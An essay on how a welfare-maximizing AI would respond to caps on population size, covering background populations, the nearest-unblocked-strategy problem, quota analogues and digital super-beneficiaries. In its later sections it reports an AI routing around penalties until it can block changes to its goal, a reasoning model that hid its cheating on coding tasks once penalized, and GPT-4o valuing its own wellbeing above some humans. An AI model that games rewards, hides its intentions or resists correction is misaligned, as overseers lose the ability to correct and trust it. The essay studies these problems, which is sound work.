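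The proof raises the members of the worse-off line, one at a time, to the levels of their counterparts in the better-off line. Each step raises the score, and after N steps both lines have the same welfare levels. They may contain different beings, but anonymity makes that irrelevant. This result is same-number dominance. Blackorby and colleagues use a version for equal shares, which they call monotonicity. They show that an optimizer with no explicit measure of welfare will still choose as if it followed such a ranking, provided that it meets two conditions. It must never waste any of the resource, and if it prefers to have nobody at one resource level, it must also prefer this at every lower level.

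Same-number dominance applies to all three soft caps described earlier and to prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian optimizer might divide resources among a hundred giants more equally than a utilitarian one would, but it would still prefer a hundred beings at level 2,000 to a hundred at level 50. Under anonymity, replacing a being with a better-off one is exactly as good as improving the original being's life by the same amount.

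A related result applies when the numbers differ. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that if one population has both higher total and higher average welfare than another, it is also better on every rule of the form f(n) × average welfare on which f levels off and each further being adds no more to f than the one before. The function min(n, N), which describes a cap on counting with shrinking weights, meets these conditions. A hundred giants at level 2,000 have a higher total and a higher average than a thousand middling minds at level 50, so every such rule favours the giants, whatever the shape of f. A ceiling on how much any one being's welfare counts could reverse that, because welfare above the ceiling would add nothing to the score.

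### The effect of past populations

Parfit's average includes everyone who ever lives, including the many beings who have already lived, but the calculation so far has included only the beings the optimizer creates. The next table adds a background population, meaning beings who exist whatever the optimizer does, with an average welfare of zero. It gives the overall average for each of the three plans in the opening table.

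| Size of background population | A million small minds | 10,000 middling minds | 100 giants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 0.091 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

With no background population, giants are best by far. With 100,000 earlier beings, middling minds are best, and with 10 million, small minds are best, as on the total view. The values in the last row are in almost the same ratio as the three totals, 10:5:2.

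Tarsney and Thomas prove that this happens in general. Adding n beings to Z earlier ones with an average of c changes the overall average by

(new total welfare − c × n)/(Z + n).

If the background population Z is enormous, the denominator is nearly the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest numerator is best. This is the critical-level formula, with the background average c as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas show that soft caps of the form f(n) × average also converge on it, as does a cap on counting if it includes the background population. When c is zero, all these views behave like the total view.

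If earlier beings were instead well off, with an average welfare of 40, the optimizer would choose giants again. The hundred giants would each count for 1,960, or 196,000 altogether, while the 10,000 middling minds would each count for 10, or 100,000. Small minds would lower the total.

Carl Shulman gave an informal version of the argument in a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2014). If n new lives are better than the background average by w, and p beings exist in the background, the new lives raise the overall average by wn/(n + p). When the background average is zero, this is the soft cap n/(n + M) with p in place of M, so the earlier result carries over. If a is ½, the optimizer's best number of new beings equals the number of old ones. If the optimizer doesn't have enough hardware for that many, it runs as many small minds as it can. If it has more than enough, it stops at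 that number and makes the minds bigger.

Much therefore depends on how the background population compares with the number of minds the optimizer could create. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming that 100 billion are alive at any time and a tenth of them die each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 500 quintillion. Even if mammals count only in proportion to their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the background population is still equivalent to about 23 trillion human lives.

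Shiller's moderate scenario could support 22 trillion digital minds in 2045 if they used all the available computing power. That is far fewer than the number of mammals that have lived, and roughly equal to the weighted figure. But a civilization that spread through space could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each, according to an estimate by Bostrom that Tarsney and Thomas cite. The animals of Earth's past would be negligible beside that number, and an optimizer on the average view would go back to making its minds larger, though it might not if there is life elsewhere. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part that anyone from Earth could ever reach, so if life is common, at least 99% of it is permanently in the background. Nobody knows whether life is common, or how well off those beings would be.

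In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) calculate how much population size can matter on the average view. They imagine ten billion people whose average welfare could rise from 1 to 1.5, and a future population of 100 quadrillion, with an average welfare of 2, who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe. With no background population, giving up the present gain is worthwhile only if it raises humanity's chance of survival by at least 25 percentage points. The required increase falls to one in 8,000 if there were ten trillion earlier beings with zero welfare, and to one in 40 million if there were 100 quintillion.

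The background population has this effect only if the measure includes it. Under the total view, a hard cap on new beings remains a cap, since the total view doesn't depend on who else exists. A fixed class weight for digital minds still leads to one being if the class has no earlier members. A designer could also tell an AI system to average only over beings its choices might affect. One reason is that it seems odd for ancient history to matter. Shulman quotes an example from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, in which world leaders decide to build an asteroid defence for future generations. They then discover that a vast and happy alien population planted life on Earth long ago, and conclude that the defence is much less important than they thought.

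Tarsney and Thomas reply that ignoring everything outside one's own future gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it can put optimizers with identical values in conflict. In their example, an earlier agent chooses between creating a being at level 0, who will die before a later agent acts, and one at level −1, who will live alongside the beings the later agent creates. The later agent then chooses between creating three beings at level 5 and one at level 6. Each agent maximizes the average welfare of those who live after it acts. If the earlier agent creates the being at level 0, the later one creates the single being at level 6, and the overall average is 3. If the earlier agent creates the being at level −1, that being lowers the later agent's average enough to make three beings at level 5 the better choice, and the overall average is 3.5. So the earlier agent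 creates a life that is worse than nothing to influence its successor, though both agents would have preferred the being at level 0 followed by three at level 5 to this outcome. Successive versions of one AI system could have the same conflict.

Including the background allows manipulation, which Tarsney and Thomas illustrate with two galaxies that can communicate but not otherwise interact. One galaxy's inhabitants accept the total view, and the other's accept the average view. The first group could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send proof of them to the second group, so that it acts as if it too accepted the total view. This would work only if the animals made a real difference to the existing background, which may already be too large for that.

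The soft cap that gives most weight to the worst off is an exception to the convergence result. Tarsney and Thomas find that, with a large background population at level 100, adding two beings at level 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. The being at 1,000 ranks above the whole background, so it has almost no weight. They also derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion, that adding one excellent life just below the best in the background can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate. They say this "seems crazy". However, if all the possible new minds would be better off than anyone in the background, the background reduces all their weights by the same factor. The optimizer then chooses among them as if nobody had lived before, so this cap still limits numbers.

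### Lives worse than nothing

An optimizer that maximizes average welfare can also raise its score by creating suffering. Suppose 100 beings are at level −10 and the optimizer can't help them. Adding 100 more at level −2 lowers the total from −1,000 to −1,200 but raises the average from −10 to −6, which the average view counts as an improvement. The score also improves, from −1,000 to −600, under a cap on counting that shrinks everyone's weight once the population exceeds 100. With the soft cap n/(n + M) and an M of 100, it rises from −5 to −4.

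Under this soft cap, adding a sufferer to a large population whose average life is bad raises the score if the new life is less than n/(n + M) times as bad as the average. When the population equals M, the new being must suffer less than half as much as the average. When the population is nine times M, it must suffer less than 90% as much. Adding bad lives can therefore be better than adding nobody, which differs from the Sadistic Conclusion that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones.

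An optimizer would usually do better by creating happy beings, but they may take more resources to create. Suppose 1,000 beings are at level −10, and the optimizer has enough resources for either one new being at level 5 or 1,000 new beings at level −1. The one happy being would raise the average only to about −9.99, while the 1,000 mildly unhappy ones would raise it to −5.5. Tarsney and Thomas point out in the earlier version that, with a large enough background population whose average is below zero, any population of good lives is worse than some larger population of bad ones. If the background average is −10, each new life at level −1 counts as a gain of 9. A life at level 100 counts as a gain of 110, so thirteen lives at level −1 count for more. They also think it plausible that past wild animals had an average welfare slightly below zero, in which case adding lives that are only very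 slightly bad would count as an improvement.

The total view with a hard cap on how many beings may exist doesn't have this fault. Adding a being at welfare level −2 always lowers the total, so the optimizer leaves the place empty.

Limiting the weight of numbers does have one attraction when lives are bad. The total view implies what Baker (2024) calls the Negative Repugnant Conclusion, that for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse. An optimizer on the total view would let a million people live in hell if that prevented enough mild discontent. The soft cap n/(n + M) avoids this, because no number of beings at level −1 can score below −1, whereas M beings at level −1,000 score −500. But the cap also limits how much terrible suffering can count. If there are already 100 times M beings at level −1,000, the optimizer would accept doubling their number if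 that made everyone's suffering 1% milder.

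## Is this a nearest unblocked strategy, and do real optimizers behave this way?

When the designers in the opening case capped the number of minds, the AI system dropped its trillion insect-like minds and planned ten colossal ones. AI safety researchers call this kind of substitute a nearest unblocked strategy. When someone forbids an optimizer's highest-ranked option, it takes the next best by the same measure, which often has the same fault. Yudkowsky describes the idea in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital.

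Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system with the goal of making humans happy. He assumes that its programmers have somehow stopped it from building the tiniest, least resource-intensive brains that can be happy, which are roughly the swarm of insect-like minds. At first the system tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for doing that. It switches to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it looks into inventing a new one. When they penalize forcing any drug on people, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying humans to do it, then running advertisements so that people will take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalize each of these plans too, and the system goes back to helping with the garbage. By the time it thinks of altering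 human brains to produce their own opiates, it is capable enough to stop anyone from changing its goal.

A penalty lowers the scores of only the plans it describes. The system therefore moves to the best plan the penalty doesn't cover, and as it gets smarter it can think of more such plans. A population cap likewise doesn't lower the scores of plans that create giant minds.

### When to expect the problem

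Yudkowsky expects this to happen when a system searches for actions with good consequences, has a wide range of options, and lacks a complete account of what is valuable.

By definition, the capped welfare maximizer searches for options by their consequences, but it is less clear whether anyone would build one. In a comment on the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that maximizing something while ruling out some bad solutions with ad hoc penalties is "totally doomed", and he expects reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky replies that advanced systems, including the approval-seeking ones Christiano had in mind, will probably end up maximizing something.

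Yudkowsky gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a domain that isn't rich. If a program is designed to avoid the centre, its designer can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent to it. The model in the previous section is nearly as simple, so anyone can work out in advance that limiting the number of minds will increase their size. A real system would have many more options, and some of them would be closer to the original swarm than giants are.

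One way around the cap is to replace minds rapidly, if the cap limits only how many exist at one time. Suppose a mind's welfare depends on the resources it uses over its whole life. In the earlier example with the square-root curve, a million units and a cap of 100, each place could go to one long life at level 100 or to 10,000 short lives at level 1, one after another. Over all hundred places, the short lives add up to a million, the same total the optimizer could have achieved with no cap. Alternatively, it might link thousands of small minds just closely enough for the rule to count them as one. Under diminishing returns, the optimizer would resort to giant minds only if the cap also ruled out options like these.

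Yudkowsky contrasts this problem with chess, where programs don't need endless patches because their programmers can tell them exactly which positions count as a win. A strict utilitarian could say that the welfare maximizer also has a complete account of value. If total welfare is all that matters, ten giants are the best use of ten places, and the optimizer has done nothing wrong. Designers who limited numbers only to protect elections or a basic income might agree. But if they did it because they wanted something like a flourishing civilization, and the swarm wasn't one, then total welfare left out part of what they valued, and limiting the number of minds doesn't restore it.

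Yudkowsky also imagines a very early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid this, it may well start moving the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

### How giants can be "nearest"

If a population cap rules out a trillion insects and an optimizer creates ten colossal minds instead, the new outcome looks nothing like the old one. It is the "nearest" unblocked strategy only in the sense that the same measure ranks it highest among the remaining options.

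The next-best option usually resembles the forbidden one. Stuart Armstrong explains why in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. The AI tried the forbidden behaviour because it scored highly, and similar behaviours are likely to score highly too.

This is also true of population caps if the designers tighten them gradually. With the square-root curve and a million units of resources, a cap of 999,999 leaves the swarm almost unchanged. A cap of 500,000 gives each mind two units and a welfare level of 1.4. That level rises to 10 at a cap of 10,000 and to 100 at a cap of 100. The optimizer always creates exactly as many minds as the cap allows, which is as close as it can get to the swarm's size, and it ends up with giants because the designers lowered the cap so far.

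In the opening case, human-sized minds had the second-highest score when everyone counted. If the designers had banned insect-like minds instead of capping the population, the AI would have run a million human-sized minds, which may be close to what the designers wanted. But this works only because the case has three designs. If minds could be any size, a ban on insect-sized minds would produce minds very slightly larger than an insect's. To get human-sized minds, the designers would have to ban everything smaller, and even then the optimizer would choose the human-sized minds that produced the most welfare, which might do nothing all day but enjoy themselves.

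### Learning from patches, or listing what is allowed

Armstrong proposed that AI systems learn the general rule behind a series of patches. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner tells it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one. Rather than wait for a rule about every colour, the robot could infer from the first few rules that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong hoped to extend this to much more varied lists. From rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people, a system might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether enough examples would achieve this or whether the system would just learn to manipulate people, and has since backed away from the post.

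Current language models would have no trouble with the vases. Population sizes are harder, because a few examples fit many different rules. Designers who reject both a trillion insect-like minds and ten colossal ones might want medium-sized minds. They might instead want the resources to go to people who already exist, or not want one kind of mind to use all the hardware. A system that chose the medium-size rule could still fill the hardware with a million identical, blissful minds.

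A preference for simple rules doesn't solve the problem in general. It helps with the vases because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, but a commenter on Armstrong's post points out that the wrong rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be that pressing the button is what counts. Yudkowsky adds that a short phrase can have a complicated meaning. The set of molecules covered by "poisonous" is very complicated, and a few labelled examples wouldn't show a system where the boundaries are. The boundaries of "a flourishing civilization" are presumably even harder to learn.

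Yudkowsky advises listing the strategies a system may use, instead of letting it do anything not yet forbidden. For the welfare maximizer, the designers might permit only human-sized minds of kinds they had already studied, and add other kinds after examining them. If the cap of ten remained, the AI would run ten such minds and leave almost all its hardware idle. Without the cap, it would run a million of them, with 1% of the welfare that the insects would have had. On the total view, giving up the other 99% is an enormous sacrifice. The optimizer would also still choose the highest-scoring item on the list, so one bad entry could make the whole list unsafe.

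### Quotas on Japanese cars

Trade economists have measured how firms respond when governments limit quantities. From 1981, Japan's trade ministry limited the number of cars each manufacturer could export to the United States, but not their value, and the manufacturers began sending better-equipped cars.

Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, explains why. Let g be the cost of making a car, and let λ be the extra profit a firm would earn if it could export one more. Adding a small feature that costs Δg is worthwhile if it makes the car better by a greater proportion than

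Δg/(g + λ).

Without a quota, λ is zero, and a $500 feature on a $5,000 car has to make the car 10% better to be worth adding. With a binding quota and a λ of $1,000, the feature has to make the car only 8.3% better, because the firm also gives up $1,000 by using one of its scarce export places, so the $500 is compared with $6,000. A 25% tariff has no such effect, because it raises the cost of the feature and the cost of the whole car in the same proportion. In a capped population, what is given up by filling a place plays the same role as λ.

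Feenstra measured quality by using the prices of basic Japanese models to estimate the cost of features such as weight, horsepower, power steering and air conditioning. The quality index in the next table shows how much these features improved. The quota premium is the estimated amount the limit added to each car's price.

| Year | Price index | Quality index | Quota premium per car |
|---|---|---|---|
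| 1980 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 1981 | 120 | 107 | $434 |
| 1982 | 129 | 113 | $707 |
| 1983 | 132 | 117 | $1,085 |
| 1984 | 139 | 121 | $1,096 |
| 1985 | 149 | 126 | $256 |

Better features account for about half of the price increase over the five years. Customers also shifted toward the more expensive models, so the average quality of the cars sold rose by even more, about 31%. Customers valued the added features at less than they cost. Feenstra estimates that in most years the loss, compared with a tariff that raised prices by the same amount, was between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading. A capped optimizer under diminishing returns wastes resources in a similar way.

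Small trucks are a useful comparison because the United States had imposed a 25% tariff on them but no quota. In *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, Feenstra (1988) found substantial upgrading in cars but no clear change in trucks, as the theory predicts. Boorstein and Feenstra found a smaller effect in American steel imports, whose quality rose by 7.4% under a restraint that lasted from 1969 to 1974. Most of the increase came in the first year.

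The quota probably doesn't explain all the improvement in cars. Quality rose by another 3.7% in 1985, when the estimated premium was too small to distinguish from zero. *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* reports that Japanese cars in France and Germany also improved between 1981 and 1983. The limits there don't seem to have been strictly binding until about 1984 in France and 1985 in Germany. Manufacturers may have sold Europeans the models they had improved for Americans, or customers everywhere may have wanted better cars.

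### Limits on fishing boats

Canada started limiting licences for salmon boats in British Columbia in 1969, after 45 years in which anyone could join the fishery. The government wanted to protect the salmon and raise fishers' earnings. *The B.C. Salmon Fishery* (Hayward, 1981) describes how boat owners adapted. At first they could move a licence from a small boat to a larger one, and by June 1970 they had replaced 186 tons of boats with 596 tons. The government then tied each licence to the tonnage of the original boat, so owners bought the licences of several small boats and combined them to cover a big one.

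| Type of boat | 1968 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Gillnetters | 3,760 | 2,832 |
| Trollers | 2,349 | 2,030 |
| Seiners | 397 | 514 |

Seiners, which circle whole schools of salmon with large nets, were the biggest and most productive boats, and the only type to become more numerous. Average tonnage rose for all three types. The total number of boats fell by 17%, while real capital grew by 49%, according to one estimate that Hayward cites. On that estimate, capital per boat rose by about 80%.

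Hayward thinks the failure came from wrongly assuming that the number of boats determines how intensively they fish, though some people blamed loopholes. Gamage's *Fishery Closures and the Ghosts of Past Mistakes* gives a similar account four decades later. By the 1980s the province's whole commercial fleet had about a thousand fewer boats, but fishers had bought better boats and gear and competed for salmon as hard as before.

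Owners of fishing boats often behave this way when regulators limit the number of licences. They make their boats longer, wider, heavier or more powerful, which FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, calls "capital stuffing". If regulators limit length, owners build wider boats or install stronger engines. Some fisheries therefore give each boat a number of capacity units based on its length, engine power and gear, and cap the total number of units. Anyone who wants a larger boat then has to buy units from someone else. Even this may only slow the growth in fishing power, since boats become more efficient in ways that the units don't measure.

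Fishing is weaker evidence than the car quota for what a welfare optimizer would do, because boat owners compete with each other and a single AI system that controlled all the hardware would have no rivals. Boats compete for the same fish, so each owner has a reason to want a bigger boat than the others even without a limit. Hayward cites figures that put the growth rate of capital at 5.7% before the limit and 3.7% after it. The licences may have slowed the growth of the whole fleet while making the typical boat bigger.

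### Eurisko and the changing rules

Eurisko was an early AI program that searched for good designs and kept finding new exploits when people changed the rules. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes its entry in a national wargame tournament in 1981. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Most entrants built about 20 huge ships, which the game's designers had concluded was best after a computer analysis. Eurisko chose 96 smaller ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won. The organizers rewrote the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited. It won again in 1982, this time with mostly very fast ships that had no armour.

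Eurisko's tricks depended on the exact wording of the rules. When a ship took a hit to its crew, the number of crew fell to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and did no harm. The rules also required each fleet to keep some fuel ships behind the lines. In a companion paper, Lenat explains that Eurisko used warships as its fuel ships and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organizers made swapping slower, but their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

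Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the organizers didn't announce the final rules for the 1982 tournament until about a week before it. The late announcement made no difference, because Eurisko had learned general principles that still applied. The organizers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won again, and Lenat withdrew it.

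The same search for victory produced two winning fleets that differed about as much as a swarm and a few giants do, with heavy armour one year and none the next. But Eurisko tended to select many small ships, and its fleet of 96 didn't use all the places available, so it isn't an example of a limit on numbers leading to larger units. Lenat also guided the search. He checked the results every morning, removed bad ideas and rewarded good ones, and claimed about 60% of the credit for the first win.

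### From theory to trained models

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models the underlying worry mathematically. A person cares about several features of the world, but the AI system's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system can't keep improving some features without making others worse. The paper gives the conditions under which optimizing the reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. If the designers of the welfare maximizer also care about, for example, variety or the people who already exist, capping the population doesn't add either to the score.

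The same paper offers some support for patching. The person can do better by updating the reward over time, as the system's behaviour reveals what the reward left out, but only if the system allows updates. Yudkowsky accepts that the happiness story might not end in disaster if the system kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, didn't deceive them and let them edit its goals, but he wouldn't want to rely on this.

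Trained models have already replaced one exploit with another. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often stated this intention in its written reasoning. When they penalized these statements, it learned to cheat without making them. Training reinforced whatever earned a reward without triggering the penalty, which had much the same effect as if the model had listed its options and chosen the next best. So a system can behave like this even if nobody designed it as an explicit maximizer.

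### What present systems value

Companies don't ask today's leading language models to maximize everyone's welfare. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants, as Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports. Anthropic writes that it wants to "respond reasonably in a state of uncertainty" about whether Claude has interests that matter morally. That leaves a lot to judgement, whereas a welfare maximizer would need a number for each being's welfare. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, is largely about which instructions a model should follow when they conflict.

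Such documents set targets that training may miss. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure the values models actually have. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, and found that larger models' choices were consistent enough to fit a single scale of value. But the scale was far from impartial. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others, and its own wellbeing above that of some humans.

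To calculate these exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used curves on which value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Each doubling then adds the same amount, so that going from one million lives to two million adds no more than going from one to two. This resembles a soft cap, though one without an upper limit. Mazeika and colleagues asked about existing lives and not about creating minds, but a logarithmic curve would matter a great deal to an optimizer that did create them. If the value of a population were ln(n) × average welfare, and welfare followed the square-root curve, its value would be proportional to

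ln(n)/√n.

This is highest when n is about 7.4, so the optimizer would create seven minds, however much hardware it had.

It is doubtful that the models have such a scale. They had to choose between two options and couldn't call them equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences language models express in surveys can change with small details of a question's presentation. If a model's priorities depend on the format of a question, it isn't consistently maximizing any measure of welfare, with or without a cap.

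## Could one being have welfare far beyond the human range?

If population size is capped, an optimizer has reason to create giant minds only if they would have far more welfare than ordinary ones. Nobody has built such a mind, so the case for them depends on what makes a life go well and on what engineers could change in a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could get more welfare from resources than humans do. Some of these matter on almost any theory of welfare. Others depend on hedonism, on which a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain, or on a preference theory, on which it goes well if the being's desires are fulfilled. One depends on an objective list theory, on which goods such as knowledge and friendship improve a life in ways that don't depend only on how the being feels about them.

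| Path | What digital minds could have | Theory of welfare | Under a cap on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Very fast copying | Almost any | Blocked |
| Cost of living | Cheaper lives | Almost any | Matters less |
| Subjective speed | More experience per year | Any on which felt time counts | Open |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasure | Hedonism | Open, up to the best human moments |
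| Hedonic range | Stronger pleasures | Hedonism | Open |
| Inexpensive preferences | Desires that are easy to satisfy | Preference theories | Open |
| Preference strength | Stronger desires | Preference theories | Open |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge, friendship and achievement | Objective list theories | Open |
| Mind scale | Larger minds | Almost any | Open |

A population cap completely blocks only one path, reproductive capacity. As Mathers objected, that path concerns many beings together outweighing humanity, not a single being doing so.

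A cap also makes low living costs matter less. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, in which case each digital mind would use 1/120 as much energy as a human. Without a cap, an optimizer could use the savings to create more minds, but once the population reaches the cap, it can only use them to make the existing minds better off. Mathers also points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital lives will be so cheap, apart from the falling price of hardware.

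The other seven paths remain available, but not all of them lead to welfare beyond the human range. Shulman and Bostrom list ways to produce welfare efficiently. An optimizer with a capped population needs beings that can each have a great deal of welfare, so a way to produce an ordinary good life with fewer resources is of little use to it.

### Faster minds

Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Such a mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Even a copy of an ordinary human mind, with ordinary pleasures and desires, could have thousands of times a person's welfare per year if it ran fast enough.

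This assumes that felt time matters, not clock time. Schukraft (2020) argues similarly in *The Subjective Experience of Time* that an animal with a faster rate of experience has more moments of pain during an injury of a given length. Schukraft estimates a 70% chance that species differ in this way to a morally relevant degree.

Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that felt time probably doesn't matter in itself. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if felt time matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself, and Mogensen examines two theories of what that could be.

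On the first theory, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to the events around them. This fits what people report after accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. But a pain doesn't seem worse just because the sufferer is thinking faster. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, but it would then be worse because of its intensity.

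On the second theory, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Mogensen considers why the number of frames might matter. If people are briefly unconscious between frames, a faster frame rate could shorten the gaps and fill more of each second with pain. However, this can only go so far. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y milliseconds, closing every gap multiplies the pain by

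(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

If conscious frames last 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 40, the pain could become at most five times as bad. For it to become a million times as bad, people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it takes up more clock time.

Many people find a thought experiment more persuasive than either theory. In it, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then simulate her life on a computer several times at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but the computations are the same, and the simulated Simone can't tell which run she is in. It seems all these lives must go equally well for her.

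Mogensen replies that one experience can be better or worse than another even if the two are impossible to tell apart from the inside. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second, while another such mind feels the same pain for two. Neither could tell at any moment which mind it was, but two seconds of pain are surely worse than one. The reply seems right for a constant pain, but it is less convincing for Simone, whose hour-long life contains every thought and feeling of the longer one.

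If clock time is what matters, a designer could also improve a happy life by slowing it down. An optimizer with a capped population might then build a mind a thousand times larger and run it a thousand times slower, with about the same number of operations per second, so super-beneficiaries would still be possible but slow. A commenter on Mogensen's summary of the argument, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, objects to the clock-time view because changing a processor's clock speed only changes the delay between steps. The commenter compares these delays to periods of unconsciousness, which add nothing to a life. On that view, Simone's lives go equally well, and a faster machine can fit more welfare into a year.

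In the same summary, Mogensen suggests replacing Schukraft's 70% with something between 10% and 30%, though without much confidence in the exact numbers. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin agree that the opposing view is reasonable and deserves at least modest credence. Modest credence may be enough for an optimizer with a capped population to favor faster minds. If there is a 10% chance that running a mind a thousand times faster multiplies its welfare by a thousand, and a 90% chance that it makes no difference, the mind's expected welfare is about a hundred times the original. An optimizer without a cap would do better to run a thousand separate minds on the same hardware, but one that had reached its cap would choose the faster mind.

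### Stronger pleasures

Evolution did not shape human pleasure to make people happy. Hunger limits how much they enjoy food, boredom and tolerance weaken most repeated pleasures, and only a few people can enjoy high status. Shulman and Bostrom argue that designers could remove such limits from a digital mind, along with most of its suffering. This change, called hedonic skew, would let the mind spend more of its time at the higher levels of pleasure that humans already know. If the best moments of a human life are fifty times as good as the average moment, a mind that always felt as good as people do in those moments would have fifty times the average person's welfare per hour, which is the most that skew alone could achieve.

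Going beyond that would take pleasures that no human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think such pleasures are possible. An animal caught in a fire can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments, but no single meal or act of mating can add as much to those chances so quickly. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designer could avoid this imbalance by making some pleasures as good as the worst pains are bad. The argument doesn't show that pleasures could be a million times stronger than that. Shulman and Bostrom say only that states completely outside human experience might be possible.

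The intensity of feeling may also have a maximum. Once a feeling takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern, it is hard to see what a stronger feeling would be like. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger mind might be more conscious and so contain a greater amount of maximally intense feeling. But a mind with a thousand times the usual amount of bliss seems much like a thousand blissful minds sharing a computer, so someone enforcing a population cap would need a reason to count it as one being.

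Mathers doubts that maximum intensity varies between minds. It is hard to say what makes one being's pleasure more intense than another's, and Mathers thinks one of the best answers implies that all minds capable of pleasure have the same maximum. If so, an insect that could feel pleasure could feel it as intensely as an enormous mind, and intensity would give a capped optimizer no reason to build anything larger than an insect. A commenter objects that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, in which case the two people can't have the same maximum for both pleasure and suffering. Mathers concedes that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

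Mathers also points out that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. That would be a serious fault in an assistant or a scientist, but according to hedonism it would not reduce the mind's own welfare, and a welfare maximizer might not need the mind to do anything else.

### Desires and achievements

On a preference theory of welfare, designers could create minds whose desires are trivially easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars and a desire for someone to press a particular red button at least once. It isn't clear that such minds would be better off than a human who got everything they wanted. If welfare is the proportion of a being's desires that come true, nobody can exceed 100%. But if each satisfied desire adds to welfare, a designer could raise one mind's welfare by giving it a billion such desires,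 for at least fourteen stars, at least fifteen, and so on.

Some philosophers exclude unreasonable desires when measuring welfare, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, and they would probably exclude the desires about stars too. Designers could instead give a mind desires for companionship or knowledge that a virtual world could easily satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom think this would meet most of the conditions that philosophers have proposed, including that the mind must endorse its own desires.

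Making desires stronger is more difficult, because the standard theory of rational choice has no common scale for comparing the strength of different beings' desires. Suppose one being assigns a utility of 0 to water, 1 to tea and 3 to coffee, and another assigns 0, 1,000 and 3,000. Both would give up a guaranteed cup of tea for a gamble between coffee and water if the chance of coffee were greater than one in three. They make all the same choices, so the larger numbers aren't evidence of a stronger desire. Some methods of putting everyone on one scale rule out most super-beneficiaries of this kind from the start. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that emotion and psychological complexity might also matter to the strength of a desire, but Mathers finds little argument that digital minds would have stronger desires than humans.

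Objective list theories seem to leave more room for welfare far beyond the human range. A digital mind could know far more than any human and maintain more deep friendships for much longer. Hurka and Tasioulas hold that the best achievements come from carrying out challenging plans with many layers of sub-plans. A mind that never lost motivation or concentration could carry out plans too elaborate for any person.

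Other goods reach a limit sooner. For example, more hardware wouldn't improve the moral record of a being that always does what is right. Mathers adds that a mind built to maximize one good might have little of the others, while on some lists of goods the best lives contain a balance. A mind that never got bored might never move on from one good to the next. These theories also have no unit for measuring whether knowing a million times as much makes a life a million times better or only slightly better.

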